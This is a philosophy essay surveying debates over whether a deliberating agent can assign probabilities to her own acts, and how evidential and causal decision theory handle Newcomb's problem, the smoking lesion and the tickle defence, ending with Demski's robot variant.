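*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) asks whether someone can treat an act as a live option and also give it a probability. Levi's second argument addresses this question. He starts from the betting rate of 1 for A, and takes this to mean that an agent with probabilities for her acts would be certain to do A. He also holds that an act she is certain not to do is not an option for her, so A would be her only option. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so the principles of rational choice would never rule out anything an agent could choose. Levi finds this unacceptable, because the point of such principles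 is to rule out some of her options. He concludes that she should have no probabilities for A and B.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects nearly every step of Levi's argument. Someone who is certain that she will order red wine is still able to order white. Even if Levi counts as options only the acts compatible with her beliefs, the principles of choice are still useful because they can confirm that red is the better choice.

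Hájek also denies that a rational agent must be certain she will choose rationally, since her evidence about her own rationality is never that good. Even if she were certain, she might not yet know which act is rational. A person could be sure she will take the better of two job offers and still spend a week working out which it is. Until she has finished, both remain possible as far as she knows. Levi could say that he means an ideal agent who sees the answer at once, but Hájek replies that such an agent would not need to deliberate.

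His other example is a tie. If two wines are equally good and the agent decides to choose by tossing a fair coin, she should give each a probability of ½. Levi's argument does not apply here, because neither option is ruled out. Levi says that in such cases her betting rate is 1 only for the claim that she will take one of the best options.

Hájek's point about doubting one's own rationality would do little to persuade Levi, who derives the agent's certainty from her betting rate, not from her confidence in her own rationality. But anyone who agrees with Rabinowicz that the betting rate does not measure belief has no reason to accept that certainty. The argument about open options therefore depends on the argument about bets.

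### Whether act probabilities have any use

Spohn also had a simpler argument, which does not mention bets. An agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. Since the act's probability plays no part in her choice, there is no reason to include it in a theory of choice. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn thinks this argument is what makes the strong thesis intuitively plausible.

Rabinowicz answers that useless beliefs need not disappear. If an agent had good evidence this morning that she would probably order fish tonight, the waiter's arrival does not discredit that evidence. He also thinks the probability can be useful. An agent with little time may sensibly give little thought to an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to take. In some problems, her growing confidence that she will do an act also changes how good the act looks, and a theorist who leaves out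 that confidence cannot explain why she wavers. Spohn replies that these matters belong to a theory of how deliberation proceeds, not to decision theory.

Joyce goes further and says that act probabilities are compulsory. To regard an act as under her control, an agent must believe that she will do it if she decides to. Write d(A) for her deciding on A. Then

$$P(A \mid d(A)) = 1$$

If she also has a probability for deciding on A, these together give her a probability for A. Liu and Price ask why she must have a probability for deciding on A. The ratio definition of conditional probability would require one, but a theorist need not adopt that definition. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability, thought it evident that someone could have a degree of belief in q given p without having a definite one in p.

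Hájek points to problems with doing without act probabilities. Bayesians commonly hold that people should change their probabilities only in response to evidence. But according to Levi and Spohn, an agent loses her probability for ordering red wine when she starts to deliberate, and has one again when she has decided. She must lose other probabilities too. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he had for her being worried would also be his probability for going to Iraq, so he must have no opinion about how likely she is to worry. For the same reason, someone who is sure that her twin will choose as she does can have no probability for the twin's choice.

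Hájek adds that people readily compare the probabilities of their own options while they deliberate. A diner can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. Someone torn between job offers from two universities may think she is more likely to accept one after its dean raises the salary by $10,000, even though she has not yet decided.

In a second paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price argue that such gaps are harmless. Their example is a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now walking around the garden, thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and she has not yet reached a new figure. She also has no settled probability that the butler will strike again. This is a good answer to the complaint that gaps would be a disaster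 for probability theory, but it does not establish the strong thesis. Marple has a gap because thinking takes time, and if she thought faster, the gap would be shorter. Liu and Price recognise this and look for a deeper reason why deliberation should exclude prediction.

### Ignoring the evidence about what one will do

Before his work with Liu, the philosopher Huw Price argued that, from her own point of view, an agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek finds this hard to believe. The agent knows what she chose in similar situations and can often feel herself leaning one way, so if anything she has better evidence than an onlooker.

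Joyce takes a position between these. He accepts that an agent may already have evidence about what she will do. But he holds that if she sees her choice as free, she does not have to match her beliefs about what she will do to that evidence. He calls this the Evidential Autonomy Thesis (quoted in Liu and Price).

Suppose a woman has ordered fish on nine of her last ten visits to a restaurant, but as she reads the menu, she becomes more and more confident that she will order the lamb. On most subjects, a belief that went against the record like this would be wishful thinking. Joyce, following the philosopher David Velleman, thinks this belief is different because an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. The woman's growing confidence that she will decide on lamb makes that decision more likely, so the confidence is evidence for itself, and when she is certain, she has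 decided. Joyce limits the thesis to acts that an agent is deliberating about now and that depend entirely on her decision, so the woman must still consider the record when she predicts what she will order next month.

Joyce's thesis makes it much less presumptuous for an agent to assign probabilities to her own acts. The woman need not claim to know from her past which dish she will choose, because her decision will settle it. But the thesis covers only what she will do, not what her act indicates about the rest of the world. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may ignore the fact that most people like her take both boxes, because her own decision will settle how many she takes, but it will not settle what is in the opaque box. If 99% of earlier one-boxers found the million, the thesis does not entitle her to ignore that when she estimates the probability of the million given that she one-boxes.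 To ignore it, she would need a stronger principle, such as Ramsey and Price's view that an agent should treat her present act as independent of everything but its effects.

Liu and Price do not think self-fulfilment fully explains why a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she will choose. If a coin has "It came up heads" written on one face and "It came up tails" on the other, the sentence that lands face up is true because it landed face up, but we can still have good evidence beforehand about which it will be. They think a better explanation is what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you think about the weather rather than about your own mind. If someone asks a diner what she is going to order while she is choosing, she thinks about the food rather than her record, and she answers by deciding. Liu and Price conclude that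 Joyce's wording is too weak, because he says only that a deliberating agent may set the evidence aside, while they think she is no longer trying to predict her choice at all.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. If the owner asks whether he will have toast tomorrow, he can answer with a prediction. If she asks whether he will have toast now and also whether he expects to, the second question just repeats the first. The guest's phone could still calculate the probability that he will order toast from his past breakfasts. Whether the guest then has a probability too depends on whether the phone counts as part of him, which Liu and Price regard as a choice about how to use the word "agent".

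They think much of the dispute is verbal in this way. Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief, so he says a deliberating agent has beliefs about what she will do. Levi uses "prediction" for a belief based on ordinary evidence, and says she has no predictions about what she will do. Both agree that she makes up her mind without first working out from her record what she will do. Levi's and Joyce's own words support this diagnosis. Levi allows that an agent could have act probabilities while she deliberates, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon", and Joyce also describes them as a kind of epiphenomenon.

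One disagreement is substantive, however. Levi insists that an agent must not use probabilities for her present options to calculate expected utilities. Joyce says that his version of CDT requires her to predict her own acts. Whatever we call these numbers, using them can change which act a theory recommends.

### A poor record and a sincere resolution

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a comment on Hájek's paper, Vavova objects that choosing a wine is too easy a case to show what is troubling about self-prediction. She borrows a harder one from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking about running a marathon, which would take months of training, and she has kept only about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. Believing that she will keep this one would go against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve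 to run. Yet people make difficult resolutions all the time, for example when they marry.

Vavova compares this with a case in which the woman always keeps her resolutions but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. According to Vavova, the woman should see them differently, because giving up is up to her and losing the lottery is not. If she treats her record like lottery odds, she is mistaken about what she controls and may cause her own failure.

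Vavova thinks that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out, so the woman can still assign a probability to her success. She knows from the record that the training will be difficult, and she would be foolish not to plan for that. Vavova sketches two ways to make this view precise. The woman might be more than 30% confident of success, although this would break the usual rule that confidence should match the known chances. Or she might treat 30% as a less secure estimate when the outcome is up to her. Vavova admits that neither proposal is fully worked out.

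Her cases do not clearly support Levi and Spohn. Running the marathon depends on dozens of later choices to get up and train, and both Levi and Joyce let an agent use ordinary evidence to predict her later choices. Only the resolution is a present option. So even if the strong thesis were true, it would not settle what the woman should infer from her record. The puzzle is more relevant to the charge about typicality. Someone needs a reason to be more confident than is usually justified for people with the same record, and "it is up to me" was equally true of the people who gave up.

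### What EDT and CDT would lose

Suppose the strong thesis is true and a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her acts. This is a problem for EDT if P(S|A) is defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A), because she would lack both. Rabinowicz, who credits the worry to Spohn, thinks it is easy to answer, because an agent can have the conditional probabilities EDT uses without having these others, as long as the missing values could be filled in without breaking the rules of probability.

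Jeffrey's original theory would have to change, since it derived probabilities for all propositions, including acts, from the agent's preferences. But Rabinowicz notes that Jeffrey later accepted gaps in these probabilities. Levi, the chief defender of the thesis, thinks it refutes Jeffrey's theory as it stood. He agrees, however, that a theory using only the probabilities of consequences given acts would survive and would give acts the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's, so EDT could still give the same advice.

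An evidentialist who relies on this reply must be careful about where P(S|A) comes from. Levi points out that descriptions of Newcomb's problem often state the predictor's reliability as the probability of a choice given the prediction, rather than the reverse. Suppose 99% of the people the predictor expects to one-box do so, and 99% of those it expects to two-box do so. To work out the probability of the million given that she one-boxes, the agent also needs a probability for the prediction. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expects her to one-box, the probability of the million given one-boxing is 99%. If she thinks the chance is only 1%, it is 50%. But assigning a probability to the prediction also commits her to a probability of one-boxing, which is 50% in the first case and about 2% in the second.

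She avoids this if she knows instead that 99% of past one-boxers found the million and 99% of past two-boxers did not. These frequencies give her P(S|A) directly, so EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000 without her having to assign a probability to her choice.

CDT needs P(S), the probability that the million is there, whatever she does. Let *a* be her probability for one-boxing. The rules of probability then require that

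$$P(\text{million}) = 0.99a + 0.01(1-a) = 0.01 + 0.98a$$

This can be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, depending on *a*. Without a value for *a*, the formula gives no probability for the million. She also can't assign a probability to the million but none to her act, because the same equation would then determine *a*. If she thought the million had a probability of 0.3, for example, she would be committed to a probability of about 0.296 for one-boxing. Rabinowicz notes that both Spohn and Levi extend the strong thesis in this way to every event whose probability differs with the agent's act. A causalist could assign a probability to the million but none to her act if she had no view about how likely the million is given each choice. But it is hard to have no such view while knowing the predictor's record.

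In Newcomb's problem, CDT can manage without the missing number, *a*. It values one-boxing at 10,000 + 980,000*a* dollars and two-boxing at 11,000 + 980,000*a*, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *a* is. The causalist can skip this calculation and reason by dominance, since two-boxing pays more whatever is in the opaque box. Such reasoning works whenever one act is better in every state that the agent cannot affect.

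In many other decisions, no option dominates. Suppose that the same kind of predictor has filled one of two closed boxes, and the agent may take only one of them. If it predicted that she would take the left box, it put $100 in that box and nothing in the other. If it predicted that she would take the right box, it put $150 in that box and nothing in the other. Neither choice is better in both states. EDT values left at $99 and right at $148.50, so it recommends the right box. Let *a* now be her probability of taking the left box. CDT values left at 1 + 98*a* dollars and right at 148.5 − 147*a* dollars, so it recommends the left box if *a* is above about 0.6 and the right box if *a* is lower. This calculation gives no recommendation to an agent who assigns no probability to her own choice.

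CDT can settle slightly more cases than dominance can if the agent may consider every possible value of *a*. If the right box would hold $15,000 instead of $150, taking it has the higher expected utility for every value of *a*, although it still pays less than the left box if the predictor expected her to go left. Levi's version of the thesis rules out this comparison because it allows no set of candidate probabilities for her options. Some formulations of CDT avoid act probabilities, but they would still need a source for the probability of the prediction.

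The charge about self-prediction is therefore a weak reason to prefer CDT. Levi uses the thesis against both theories and denies that Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually describe it, is a proper decision problem. A causalist who wants to keep her theory's advice about the two closed boxes must agree with Joyce that the agent can predict her own choice. An evidentialist can leave the question open, provided that the agent can tell from her evidence how likely each state is given each act.

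## The smoking lesion: whether knowing one's desires removes the correlation

Philosophers disagree about whether one-boxing is a mistake, so critics of EDT have looked for a case in which its advice is plainly wrong. The most famous is the smoking lesion. In Ahmed's version, from *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a woman called Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smokers get lung cancer far more often than nonsmokers, but in her world smoking is harmless. Some people have a lesion that causes both the cancer and a desire to smoke. Susan would enjoy smoking, and would much rather not get cancer. Almost everyone thinks she should smoke, because abstaining won't remove a lesion.

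Suppose Susan's world has 2,000 people, half of whom have the desire to smoke. Of those with the desire, 80% have the lesion and 90% smoke. Of those without it, 5% have the lesion and 10% smoke.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with the desire | 900 | 720 | 100 | 80 |
| 1,000 people without it | 100 | 5 | 900 | 45 |
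| Everyone | 1,000 | 725 | 1,000 | 125 |

For someone who knows only the totals, the probability that Susan has the lesion is 0.725 if she smokes and 0.125 if she abstains. Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, that cancer lowers Susan's utility by 100, and that smoking raises it by 10. Smoking's expected utility under EDT is then 10 − 72.5 = −62.5, and abstaining's is −12.5, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because it is better by 10 whether or not she has the lesion.

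Now suppose Susan knows that she has the desire. Only the top row of the table applies to her, and there the lesion is equally common among smokers (720 out of 900) and abstainers (80 out of 100), so her probability of having it is 0.8 whether or not she smokes. EDT values smoking at −70 and abstaining at −80, so it recommends smoking by the same margin as CDT. Her prospects are worse than she thought when she knew only the totals, because the desire is evidence of the lesion, but smoking gives her no further evidence of it.

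### The tickle defence

Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the "tickle", or urge to smoke, that Susan can feel. Huttegger credits it to Jeffrey and Eells. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains Eells's version with a causal diagram in which a gene causes both cancer and smoking, and the urge lies on the path from the gene to smoking. Taking the urge into account therefore removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, just as taking a genetic test would.

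Ahmed's version has two premises. The first, which he calls mental causation, is that the lesion causes smoking only through the agent's beliefs and desires before she decides. The second, transparency, is that she already knows enough about those beliefs and desires that she learns nothing more about them from her choice. This doesn't require complete self-knowledge. It follows from the two premises that her choice is no evidence about the lesion.

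For Susan, the defence needs three things to be true:

1. The lesion affects whether she smokes only through her desire.
2. She knows whether she has the desire.
3. Her probabilities already reflect this knowledge when she chooses.

Critics were attacking the defence by 1983, when Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong*. Each of the three conditions can fail.

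### A lesion that bypasses the desire

Suppose that among people with the desire, those with the lesion smoke 95% of the time and those without it 70% of the time. The overall smoking rate in this group is still 90%, but now 760 of its 900 smokers have the lesion, as do 40 of its 100 abstainers. Even if Susan knows she has the desire, her probability of having the lesion is about 0.84 if she smokes and 0.4 if she abstains, so under EDT she should abstain.

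Bas van Fraassen suggested a case like this, in which the gene also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent is then choosing whether to try to smoke, not whether to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. To illustrate with the figures above, suppose that 95% of people with the desire try to smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Those with the lesion always succeed, and the others succeed about 74% of the time. The smoking rates are the same as before, but 80% of those who try have the lesion, as do 80% of those who don't, so under EDT Susan should try. Schwarz thinks this reply is right in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's chapter.

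It works because the lesion acts after the decision. A lesion could also influence how people reason, for example by making them quicker to accept arguments for smoking. Trying to smoke would then be evidence of the lesion, and Susan could not remove the correlation by attending to her desires. A commenter on the forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* says the problem is then ill defined, because some strategies may not be open to a person with the lesion. That seems hasty, since a lesion can make a conclusion more likely without forcing it on anybody. But EDT's advice to abstain would be much less obviously wrong here, because the case is more like Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may be responding to the way an agent reasons. The post accepts the tickle defence for smoking but not for Newcomb's problem, on the ground that the predictor anticipates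 what the agent does, not what she feels inclined to do.

### What Susan knows before she chooses

Schwarz is more worried by the assumption that Susan knows her desires. Ahmed, citing the philosopher Paul Horwich, hints that an agent without full information about her own credences and utilities could not apply the rules of decision theory. Schwarz thinks this is a confusion. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that maximises expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires, and she can do that even if she doesn't know them well enough to calculate it.

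Schwarz seems right that rationality doesn't guarantee self-knowledge. The tickle defence therefore needs a separate reason to believe that Susan can recognise her desire. As Lewis objected, the defence helps less if she is unsure. The ordinary version of the story provides such a reason, because people can usually tell whether they want a cigarette.

Ahmed also suggests that if Susan doesn't know about her desire at the start, she will find out by deliberating. As she decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will smoke, and from this she can infer that she probably has the desire. The correlation between smoking and cancer should then disappear.

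Schwarz replies that Susan gets the information too late to use it. If she is certain that she will smoke, smoking is no longer bad news, but by then she has made up her mind, and the value of abstaining is undefined. If she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news. Suppose that she hasn't noticed the desire and knows only the totals in the table. At first she thinks she is 50% likely to smoke, which makes her probability of having the lesion 0.425. When she becomes 90% confident that she will smoke, it rises to 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.665. But the probability is still 0.725 if she smokes and 0.125 if she abstains, so EDT still recommends abstaining.

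This calculation assumes that Susan's growing confidence changes the probability of smoking but not the two conditional probabilities. Those could change too if she learned something else about herself as she deliberated, and the metatickle version of the defence relies on this. Jeffrey looked for a similar answer in *Decision*, using changes in an agent's probabilities to distinguish acts that promote a condition from acts that are only symptoms of it. Without an addition of this kind, Susan can't get the knowledge she needs just from noticing which way she is leaning.

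### People who smoke without calculating

The smoking rates in the table come from people who mostly smoke because they feel like it. Susan is comparing expected utilities, so she may wonder whether their figures apply to her, even if she can't tell whether she has the desire. Another answer in the same forum discussion is that if the lesion doesn't affect the ability to reason, smoking that results from reasoning needn't be correlated with cancer, although smoking in general is.

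Schwarz reconstructs an argument of Ahmed's along these lines. Suppose that smoking is worse news than abstaining, that Susan knows this, and that she also knows she would abstain only for this reason. If she abstains, she learns that she avoids acts that are bad news. That may suggest that she follows EDT, but it gives her no evidence about whether she has the lesion. So smoking isn't worse news than abstaining, which contradicts what we supposed. The argument is appealing because it doesn't require Susan to know whether she has the desire.

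Schwarz isn't sure that he follows this reasoning, and it leaves a gap. Imagine that all 2,000 people in Susan's world follow EDT and rely on the figures 0.725 and 0.125. They all abstain, including those with the desire. Abstaining is then no sign of good health, since 850 of the 2,000 abstainers have the lesion, a rate of 0.425, the same as in the whole population. But because nobody smokes, there is no data for estimating the probability of the lesion given smoking. That probability depends on why someone in this population might smoke anyway.

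If one person in a hundred smokes because of an arithmetic mistake, and the desire is unrelated to who makes the mistake, the lesion rate among smokers is also 42.5%. Smoking is then no evidence of the lesion, and EDT recommends it. Suppose instead that cravings sometimes overcome people's resolve, so that 10% of those with the desire smoke and only 1% of the others do. The lesion is then present in about 73% of smokers and 41% of abstainers, and EDT recommends abstaining. An evidentialist could answer, as Ahmed answered van Fraassen, that giving in to a craving isn't the same as choosing to smoke. Susan wants to know what a deliberate decision to smoke would indicate, and the lesion rate among people who gave in to a craving doesn't show that.

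So she has grounds for setting the general smoking rates aside if people with and without the desire would reach the same decision by reasoning, as they would with the utilities above. But a strong desire also changes what it is reasonable to do. If smoking were worth 70 rather than 10 to people with the desire, then under EDT they should smoke even with the figures 0.725 and 0.125, while those who cared less about it should abstain. A deliberate choice to smoke would then be evidence of the desire, and so of the lesion.

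Schwarz describes a case like this, called Smoking Lesion 2. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so overwhelming that people with the gene would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and not have it. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know that. She slightly prefers smoking to abstaining, and strongly prefers not getting cancer. Since everyone with the gene smokes, abstaining would show that she almost certainly lacks it. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, though he can't see anything wrong with it.

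In his version, people's reasoning preserves the correlation, so Ahmed's argument fails in at least some cases. The case also requires an agent who knows so little about herself that she can't tell a mild liking for cigarettes from a craving that matters more to her than her life. If she noticed that she would give up smoking to avoid cancer, she could infer that she lacks the gene, and EDT would let her smoke. Although critics fault the tickle defence for expecting too much self-knowledge from ordinary agents, this counterexample works only for an agent with much less of it than most people seem to have. Schwarz denies that this makes the case unrealistic, pointing out that according to many popular psychological theories, people act on desires they don't know about.

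### Whether real people face such choices

Ahmed uses the tickle defence as part of a broader argument. His chapter on realistic cases considers remedial, medical and economic examples in which EDT and CDT supposedly disagree, and he rejects most of them. The exceptions are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither theory's advice is obviously wrong. If he is right, EDT gives plainly bad advice only in situations that nobody is likely to meet. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a talk, also argues that the theories rarely disagree in practice, and that when they do, we can often deal with the problem by changing some other part of its description. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection Ahmed edited, is more willing to allow real cases, and suggests they might arise in monetary policy and elections as well as in prisoner's dilemmas.

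Schwarz thinks even the case with the boxes could really happen. The agent only needs reason to believe in a predictor, not an actual one. In his example, you have just swallowed a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter shows you a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box with either $1,000 or nothing, and tells you that the money you find will go to your favourite charity. He says that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he put $1,000 in today's opaque box only if you took just the opaque box yesterday. You have watched him make the offer to other people on successive days and correctly foresee their choices. Those people could be paid actors and his story could be false, but Schwarz expects that many people in your position would still be more than 80% confident that it was true.

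That would be more than enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Suppose you give the story a probability of 0.8 and think that, if it is true, there is a 90% chance that you did yesterday whatever you do today. If the story is false, your choice is no evidence about what is in the opaque box. The probability of the $1,000 is then higher by 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.64 if you take one box, which is worth $640 to the charity, while the second box adds only $10. You also no longer rely on statistics about how other people choose, because your choice today is your evidence about your choice yesterday. You use the other participants only to judge whether the experimenter is telling the truth.

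Schwarz suggests, using a case from Michael Resnik's textbook *Choices*, that Calvinists who believe in predestination effectively face a Newcomb problem in real life. But he doesn't think much depends on finding real examples. If we can coherently imagine a case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice, that is a serious problem for EDT, however rarely the case occurs. This is a fair requirement for a theory of what rationality is, so Ahmed's survey can't vindicate EDT by itself. The survey is more useful against the objection about introspection. Most people know when they want a cigarette, so an evidentialist can accept that EDT would give a very unusual agent strange advice while denying that it misleads ordinary ones.

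### When there is no common cause to hold fixed

The tickle defence brings EDT into line with CDT by adding to what the agent knows. Vassend describes this as a general strategy in which an evidentialist avoids a spurious correlation by conditioning on a confounder, meaning a common cause of the act and the outcome, or on something on the path between them. CDT reaches the same result in another way. In the version Vassend prefers, an agent works out the effect of an act by imagining that she sets the act from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. For Susan, this leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.425 whether she smokes or not, even if she knows nothing about her desire.

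The revised form of EDT in *Egan and Agents* doesn't require Susan to know about it either. It includes a test for cases in which ordinary EDT would mislead an agent because her act is correlated with something it does not cause. In those cases, the agent replaces her real conditional probabilities with fictional ones that are equal for all her acts. Vassend considers a similar move and presumes no evidentialist would accept it. He argues that if an evidentialist may use whatever probabilities give CDT's answer, the two theories no longer really differ. The objection has some force against *Egan and Agents*, because if Susan believes smoking would be a sign of the lesion but calculates as if it were not, she is no longer using her act as evidence.

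Vassend's main argument is about a case with no confounder to condition on. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about computers and there is no repair shop nearby, so you can either leave it alone or try to fix it yourself. You should obviously leave it alone, and Vassend thinks it is also obvious that this is because leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, while tinkering will make it less likely. He objects that EDT can't represent both reasons at once.

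Suppose the computer has frozen about one week in three, so you give it a probability of 2/3 of getting through the next week. If leaving it alone makes no difference, the probability given that you leave it alone is also 2/3. Suppose the probability given that you tinker is 1/3. Your overall probability must be the average of these two, weighted by how likely you are to take each action. If you are 25% likely to tinker, the average is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.58. This is inconsistent with the 2/3 you started with.

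Vassend requires only that your other probabilities be consistent with some assignment of probabilities to your own acts. He doesn't assume that you actually have probabilities for those acts. It would be irrational, for instance, to think you have a 20% chance of passing an exam if you study and 20% if you don't, but a 90% chance overall. However, his proof needs a slightly stronger assumption, because the figures for the computer are consistent if the probability that you will tinker is zero. Your overall probability is then just the probability given that you leave it alone. He could exclude this case by adopting the weak thesis from the debate about self-prediction, which rules out a probability of zero for an option.

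CDT avoids the contradiction by using more than one set of probabilities. It keeps the original set if you leave the computer alone and uses others if you interfere. Vassend illustrates this with a simple mechanism that works well only when two parts are in the same state. Suppose they match 90% of the time, and the first part is equally likely to be in either state. If you force the second part into one state, you break the link between them, and they match only half the time. If you do nothing, they still match 90% of the time.

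EDT nevertheless gives the right advice in Vassend's example, because the computer is more likely to work if you leave it alone (2/3) than if you tinker (1/3). Vassend objects that an evidentialist can say this only by giving up the natural practice of matching her overall probability that the computer will work to its past record. But she has a good reason to give it up, because the record comes from times when nobody was tinkering with the computer. She should instead match the record to her probability that the computer will work given that she leaves it alone. Her overall probability should be lower if there is some chance that she will tinker.

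Vassend would answer that she now views herself and the computer as a single system, and can no longer form an opinion about the computer apart from her own plans. This is a problem if she wants to give his explanation of why she should leave the computer alone, which treats leaving it alone as a choice that changes nothing. But it isn't a case of bad advice, and knowing her own desires perfectly wouldn't remove the problem.

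## A robot that cannot read its own preferences: deciding with imperfect self-knowledge

The tickle defence works for agents who recognise their own desires. David Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should also work for people who do not know their own minds, since they have to make decisions too.

An argument in Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) suggests that anyone deliberating lacks some self-knowledge. Someone who is deliberating is not yet sure what she will do. If she knew her credences, her utilities and the standard of rationality she would follow, she would know what she was going to do, so she must be unsure about at least one of them. Lewis was discussing an evidentialist facing a variant of Newcomb's problem, and he thought she was most plausibly unsure about the standard.

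This weakens the tickle defence less than it may seem to. A woman can know exactly how much she wants a cigarette even if she doesn't know which decision theory she will follow or hasn't finished the calculation. In the smoking lesion case, smoking is correlated with the lesion through her desire, so smoking is bad news only if she is unsure how strong that desire is.

### How much doubt is enough

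In the smoking lesion, 90% of the people with the desire smoke and 80% have the lesion, compared with 10% and 5% of the people without it. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she has the desire. By Bayes's rule, her probability of having it if she smokes is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.72}{0.74} \approx 0.973$$

Her probability of having the lesion if she smokes is therefore 0.973 × 0.8 + 0.027 × 0.05, or about 0.78. If she abstains, her probability of having the desire falls to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and her probability of having the lesion is about 0.28. With the same utilities as before (smoking adds 10 and cancer subtracts 100), EDT gives these values:

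| How sure she is that she has the desire | Chance of the lesion if she smokes | Chance of the lesion if she abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.125 | −62.5 | −12.5 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.28 | −68.0 | −28.1 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.56 | −69.6 | −55.9 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.74 | −69.9 | −73.8 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −70.0 | −80.0 |

If she is 95% sure that she has the desire, she learns almost nothing from smoking, because she already expected to have it. Abstaining would surprise her and make her much less sure that she has it. EDT counts that as a reason to abstain, and recommends smoking only when she is more than about 98.3% sure of her desire. If smoking were worth 1 unit instead of 10, she would have to be about 99.85% sure. CDT recommends smoking in every row.

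Someone with a strong craving for a cigarette is probably that sure. But people are often less sure about other desires, such as whether they want a job for the work or the status. If such a desire were linked to something terrible, an agent following EDT could give up a harmless pleasure because of a few percentage points of doubt about whether she had the desire.

### Robots that act on desires they cannot inspect

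The AI researcher Abram Demski tried to construct a clean case of this kind in a forum post, *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (a steelman is the strongest version of an argument). He considers the original smoking lesion ill-posed because people with the lesion would not smoke more than others if they all followed EDT. He wanted an example in which the agents' own decisions produce the correlation.

His robots have two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs about the world and has no information about what the robot wants. The other combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function and picks an act. The first part cannot observe the second, so the robot can form beliefs about its preferences only by seeing what it does, which rules out the tickle defence.

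Half the robots love smoking, which is worth 10 to them. The other half are indifferent to it and would lose 1 by paying for something to smoke. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not that robot smokes. Being destroyed has a utility of −100 for every robot. The robots know all this, but none can see the list.

| | The hunter destroys it | The hunter spares it |
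|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Indifferent robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Indifferent robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-loving robot that follows CDT gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list, whether or not it smokes. Smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so it smokes. For an indifferent robot, smoking is worth −51 and abstaining is worth −50, so it abstains.

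EDT's advice depends on what the other robots do. If all smoke-lovers smoked and no indifferent robot did, smoking would be a sure sign of being on the list. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at −90 and abstaining at 0, and would abstain, so this pattern is unstable. Now suppose no robot chooses to smoke, but each occasionally smokes at random, as learning programs do when they explore. Smoking is then no evidence of being on the list. A smoke-lover values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and would choose to smoke, so this pattern is unstable too.

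Demski's solution is an equilibrium in which smoke-lovers smoke only slightly more often than robots do at random. One commenter derived the exact ratio. When half the robots love smoking, the smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, which makes smoking worth 10 − 60 = −50 to a smoke-lover, the same as abstaining. If the random smoking rate is 1%, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. Smoke-lovers smoke often only if they make up more than 90% of robots, because a robot that abstains is then still very likely to be on the list. At 95%, about 53% of them smoke.

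The hunter destroys every smoke-lover under either theory. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT end up with −90 each, while those that follow EDT average almost −100, because nearly all of them have given up smoking to avoid learning that they are smoke-lovers. An evidentialist therefore cannot defend EDT by saying that her robots do better. Demski thinks it would not help to let the robots choose a policy as soon as they are built, because they already know as much about themselves then as they do later.

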